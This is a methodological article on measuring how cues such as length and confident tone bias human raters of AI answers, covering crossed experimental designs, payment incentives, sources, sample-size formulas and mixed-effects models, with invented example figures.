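Bradley-Terry coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, which makes them hard to compare with percentages. LMSYS reported a length coefficient of 0.249, so a one-unit increase on its standardized length scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%, or a 90% chance to 92%.

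Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages. In the invented population, raters prefer the wrong answer 50% of the time when it is long and 20% of the time when it is short. The first percentage is 2.5 times the second, but the odds ratio is 4. Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing the percentages alongside the odds ratio.

### How noise dilutes an estimate

Careless replies usually make a bias look smaller. If raters accidentally give the opposite reply with probability e, a preference's measured distance from 50% is its true distance multiplied by 1 − 2e. When e is 10%, the raw preference for length in the invented population falls from 18 points to 14.4, and the difference in wrong preferences falls from 30 points to 24. If correctness judgments are equally noisy, the approval-judgment gap falls from 7 points to 5.6.

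The same noise raises the share of wrong judgments from 31% to 34.8%. It also lowers the share of long answers that raters judge correct from 61% to 58.8%. Since 60% are actually correct, the net error changes from 1 point in favor of long answers to 1.2 points against them, even though the raters' underlying opinions are the same.

People may not notice when their recorded choice is wrong. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants failed to detect 91% of the cases in which the researcher had secretly swapped their preference. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The strength of what the models learned fell by half once between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupted, but the usual accuracy score barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score could miss the damage.

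Researchers can estimate e from repeated questions and use it to partly correct for noise. If the observed preference is 12 points above chance and e is 10%, dividing 12 by 0.8 recovers the original 15. This works only if accidental replies are equally likely whichever answer the rater favors. If tired raters tend to choose the longer answer without reading either, their carelessness adds to the apparent length bias, and the correction would increase the overestimate.

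## Combining the designs in one experiment

A researcher can combine the designs by crossing three factors in one experiment: the question raters answer (preference or correctness), the cue (present or absent) and the gold label (right or wrong). Comparing preferences with correctness judgments doesn't by itself isolate the effect of a cue, and adding a cue without comparing the two judgments doesn't show whether raters enjoy it or are misled by it.

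### Three versions of each pair

The researcher starts with questions that each have one right answer and one wrong one, similar in length and style. A second version of each answer adds only the cue, such as a confident tone. The researcher then makes three pairs for each question: neither answer has the cue, only the right one has it, or only the wrong one has it. Each rater sees one pair per question, so they can't compare the two versions of an answer, but they see all three kinds of pair during the study. For each pair, they say which answer they prefer and which they think is correct.

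The analysis follows one answer in each pair, the target. In pairs with a cue, the target is the answer that has the cue. In plain pairs, either answer can be the target. These are invented results for a confident tone.

| Target answer | Raters prefer it | Raters judge it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 72% | 76% |
| Right, confident | 86% | 82% |
| Wrong, plain | 28% | 24% |
| Wrong, confident | 54% | 38% |

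The main contrast is the cue's effect on approval minus its effect on correctness judgments:

right answers: (86 − 72) − (82 − 76) = 8 points

wrong answers: (54 − 28) − (38 − 24) = 12 points

The average is 10 points. Unlike the approval-judgment gap, this contrast leaves out other reasons for liking an answer. Even in the plain pairs, raters prefer the right answer less often than they judge it correct, so some of them prefer the wrong one for reasons other than tone. Those reasons apply with and without the cue, so the subtraction removes their effect.

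With forced choices, the plain pairs cancel out of the average because the shares for their right and wrong answers add up to 100%. The contrast is the average preference for confident answers, (86 + 54)/2 = 70%, minus the average share judging them correct, (82 + 38)/2 = 60%. The researcher still needs the plain pairs to see how the cue affects right and wrong answers separately. Here, confidence raises the share of raters who judge the wrong answer correct from 24% to 38%, which the average does not show.

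The lawyers' study by Yang and colleagues is close to this design, but it can't provide the contrast because it had no gold labels and reversed the answer lengths only when measuring preferences.

### What the patterns mean

If a confident tone raises both preferences and correctness judgments by 20 points, the contrast between the two effects is zero, but the tone has still misled people. They may prefer the confident answer because they believe it, or believe it because they like it. Either way, a developer who replaced the preference question with a correctness question would get labels with the same bias.

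If the tone changes only preferences, raters like it but don't mistake it for a sign of correctness. For factual requests, a developer could then largely avoid the tone's effect by asking raters which answer is correct.

A cue might also change only correctness judgments. Technical jargon could do this if raters took it as a sign of expertise but found it no more pleasant to read. The contrast would then be negative, and a study that collected only preferences would show no bias.

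Finally, the cue may affect correctness judgments only when the facts are hard to check. To test this, the researcher has a separate group time how long each fact takes to verify, then sorts the questions by that time before the main study begins. If a confident tone raises acceptance of wrong answers by 2 percentage points when a fact takes one minute to check and by 18 points when it takes ten, raters are probably using tone as a substitute for knowledge. Wrong answers are a better test than right ones because if 97% of raters already accept an easy right answer, the cue can raise acceptance by at most 3 points.

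### Paying for correct judgments

A rater may judge a wrong answer correct because they can't spot the error or because they don't care enough to think about it. Paying raters for each judgment that matches the gold label gives those who don't care a reason to try.

Political scientists used such payments to study why Americans disagree about facts along party lines. For *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna ran two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, asking about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some respondents earned $1 or $2 per correct answer. The researchers measured partisan bias as the share of respondents' answers that were wrong in their party's favor, minus the share wrong in the other direction. Bias was 11.5 points without payment (39.6% minus 28.1%) and 6.1 points with it.

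Bullock, Gerber and colleagues reported a somewhat larger effect in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). According to Prior and colleagues, payment reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. Across 23 payment treatments in American surveys, the average reduction was about a third.

These reductions could reflect a change in candor or in effort. People may have known the less flattering answer and admitted it once honesty paid, or they may have stopped guessing in their party's favor and thought harder. Prior and colleagues' results fit either explanation. In their second survey, the median time to complete a screen was 9 seconds without payment and 30 seconds with it, but the paid group also had more instructions to read, so the times don't prove that people thought harder. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, conclude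 that partisan differences often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is difficult to determine. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous".

The second survey also tested a free alternative, a message asking people to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. The researchers used one-sided tests, and neither reduction would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The message barely changed the share of correct answers (33.2% to 33.5%), but people made fewer errors in their party's favor and more against it. In a study of AI answers, the same pattern would shrink a cue's net effect without reducing raters' mistakes, so the researcher should report both the net effect and the error rate.

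Payment can't help people who have no way of knowing the answer. In the same survey, the payment and the message reduced bias among people with more political knowledge but made no difference among those with little. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024), payment did little to change what partisans believed about unfamiliar claims that are hard to evaluate.

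Bullock and colleagues also paid people for saying "don't know", which reduced the partisan gap further. A study of AI answers could pay 10 cents for a correct judgment, 6 cents for "I can't tell" and nothing for a wrong judgment. A rater who wants to earn the most should choose an answer only when they are more than 60% sure of it, so fewer recorded judgments will be guesses.

The researcher can separate effort from candour by keeping everyone on the screen for the same length of time, or by announcing the payment only after raters have read both answers. The late announcement works only once, since raters will expect payment from then on. Raters may also look up the correct answers. Prior and colleagues discouraged this with time limits. Graham, a political scientist, avoided it by paying for answers nobody could know yet, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan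 economic views after Trump win*. He found no evidence that people were exaggerating their economic views to make a political point.

### Payments in studies of AI

Payment had little effect on accuracy in two studies of people working with AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed data that an AI had extracted from emissions tables, and performance-based pay didn't improve their accuracy.

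*ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot. The pilot that paid for correct answers had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, and its conversations were slightly longer. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time, but the comparisons weren't independent. The participants also answered questions rather than judging finished answers.

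People checking AI output may therefore make most of their mistakes because they can't find the error, not because they don't care. But the evidence is thin. A bonus may be too small to matter, and people who already take paid rating work seriously have little extra effort to give.

The researcher should also base payment on whether a rater's judgment matches the gold label, because raters could game a bonus for spending longer on an answer or opening a source. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people could accept an AI's recommendation or solve the task themselves, and some tasks carried a bonus for solving them. Reliance on the AI was 45% without a bonus and 10% with one, but some participants chose to solve a task and then submitted the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus.

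### Giving raters time and sources

If raters can't tell which answer is right, they may need more time and sources to check. The researcher can test this alongside payment by assigning raters to four groups, which get the extra time and sources, payment, both, or neither. The invented figures below show how many percentage points a confident tone adds to the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct.

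| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| One minute, no sources | 14 | 13 |
| Ten minutes, with sources | 10 | 3 |

Payment alone hardly helps here because raters cannot check the answers. Sources help somewhat, and help much more when raters have a reason to use them. If payment alone had reduced the effect from 14 points to 3, the raters would already have known enough to judge the answers. The groups without sources need a firm time limit, or paid raters will search the web and the researcher will mistake the effect of sources for the effect of payment.

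The type of source raters are given affects how well they judge correctness. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Gemini models. They tried ten forms of AI assistance on the sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong, but even this stopped helping as raters gained practice. A researcher should therefore provide documents without verdicts, and compare raters with similar amounts of experience.

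Researching an answer online can also make people more confident in it when it is wrong. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers by GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Experimenters therefore have to analyze right and wrong answers separately. If sources lead raters to accept more of both, the raters may only have become more lenient.

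The researcher should offer payment and sources only for the correctness question and, where possible, collect preferences first, so that checking the answers doesn't influence how much raters say they like them.

### How many ratings the study needs

In the confident-tone example, raters prefer the confident answer 70% of the time and judge it correct 60% of the time. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The required sample size depends on whether the same people answer both questions.

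If they do, the number of rater-item pairs, each consisting of one rater's two replies about one item, is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

The formula is based on McNemar's test. Here g is the gap (0.10) and d is the share of discordant choices. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.20, n is about 155.

With separate raters, the number in each group is

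n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / g²

where a is 0.70, b is 0.60 and m is their average, 0.65. This gives about 356 per group, or 712 in total. Each rater has to read the answers before replying, so the study with separate groups requires more than four times as much reading.

The advantage of using the same raters depends on how often their two replies agree. If 40% of choices were discordant, the study would need about 312 rater-item pairs instead of 155. If raters' preferences were independent of their correctness judgments, 46% of choices would be discordant and the study would need about 359 pairs. Researchers can estimate the discordant share in a small pilot.

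These figures apply to the average over right and wrong answers. Detecting a 10-point contrast for wrong answers alone requires comparing the gap with the cue to the gap without it, and each gap has its own sampling error. If 20% of choices are discordant in both conditions, the study needs about 307 rater-item pairs per condition, or 614 in total.

### Raters and items as samples

Both formulas assume that every rater-item pair is independent, but each person rates many items and many people rate each item, so the study needs more ratings than they indicate.

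When every rater sees every item, the sampling variance of the estimated gap is roughly

variance between raters / number of raters + variance between items / number of items + remaining variance / (raters × items)

Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters and also across items. The variance between raters and the variance between items are then 0.01 each, and the remaining variance is 0.17. These add up to the 0.19 (d − g²) in the first formula. To keep 80% power, the total variance of the estimated gap can be no more than about 0.00127.

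| Raters | Items each rater sees | Rater-item pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | – |
| 10 | 99 | 990 |
| 20 | 24 | 480 |
| 40 | 14 | 560 |

With five raters, the first term alone is 0.002, and adding items can't reduce it. Even the smallest design in the table needs about three times the original 155.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems captured the emotion in each of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. In a conventional analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. None did when the researchers treated the three speakers as a sample of possible raters. They calculated that a reliable ranking would require 27 raters with the same sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with three raters.

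The effect of length also varied between those raters, as did the effect of emoji. Each additional emoji raised one person's rating by 0.33 points on a 5-point scale and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third person's. The average of these three effects would be a poor predictor of how a fourth rater would respond.

For the crossed experiment, researchers can allow for such differences with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats both raters and items as random samples from larger populations:

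log-odds of choosing the target = baseline + cue + question + gold label + (cue × question) + other interactions + rater terms + item terms

The cue × question term measures how much more the cue affects preferences than correctness judgments. The rater terms allow people to differ in how likely they are to choose the target and in how they respond to the cue, the question and the combination of the two. The item terms allow the same differences between items. Another term should link each person's two replies about the same item. Without separate cue × question effects for raters and items, the analysis can overstate how strongly a few people's tastes support a conclusion about everyone. The model works in log-odds, so the researcher should convert its predictions to percentages before reporting the contrast.

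### A cheaper version

Expert ratings are expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time in their study at about $48,500. A researcher with a small budget can leave out the payment and source groups. The plain pairs can go too, because they cancel out of the average contrast. The cue must still appear equally often on right and wrong answers.

The remaining money should go toward checking for carry-over. The main group states all its preferences first and then goes through the pairs again to judge correctness, so the earlier question can affect only the correctness judgments. A separate, randomly assigned group judges only correctness. If the main group judges the confident answer correct 68% of the time and the separate group does so 55% of the time, stating a preference has probably influenced the main group's correctness judgments.

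With a small separate group, the researcher can detect only a large influence of one question on the other. With 200 independent judgments from the main group and 100 from the separate group, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. If the two groups differ by more than that, the researcher can instead compare the main group's preferences with the separate group's correctness judgments. That estimate is less precise, but neither set of replies was influenced by the other question.
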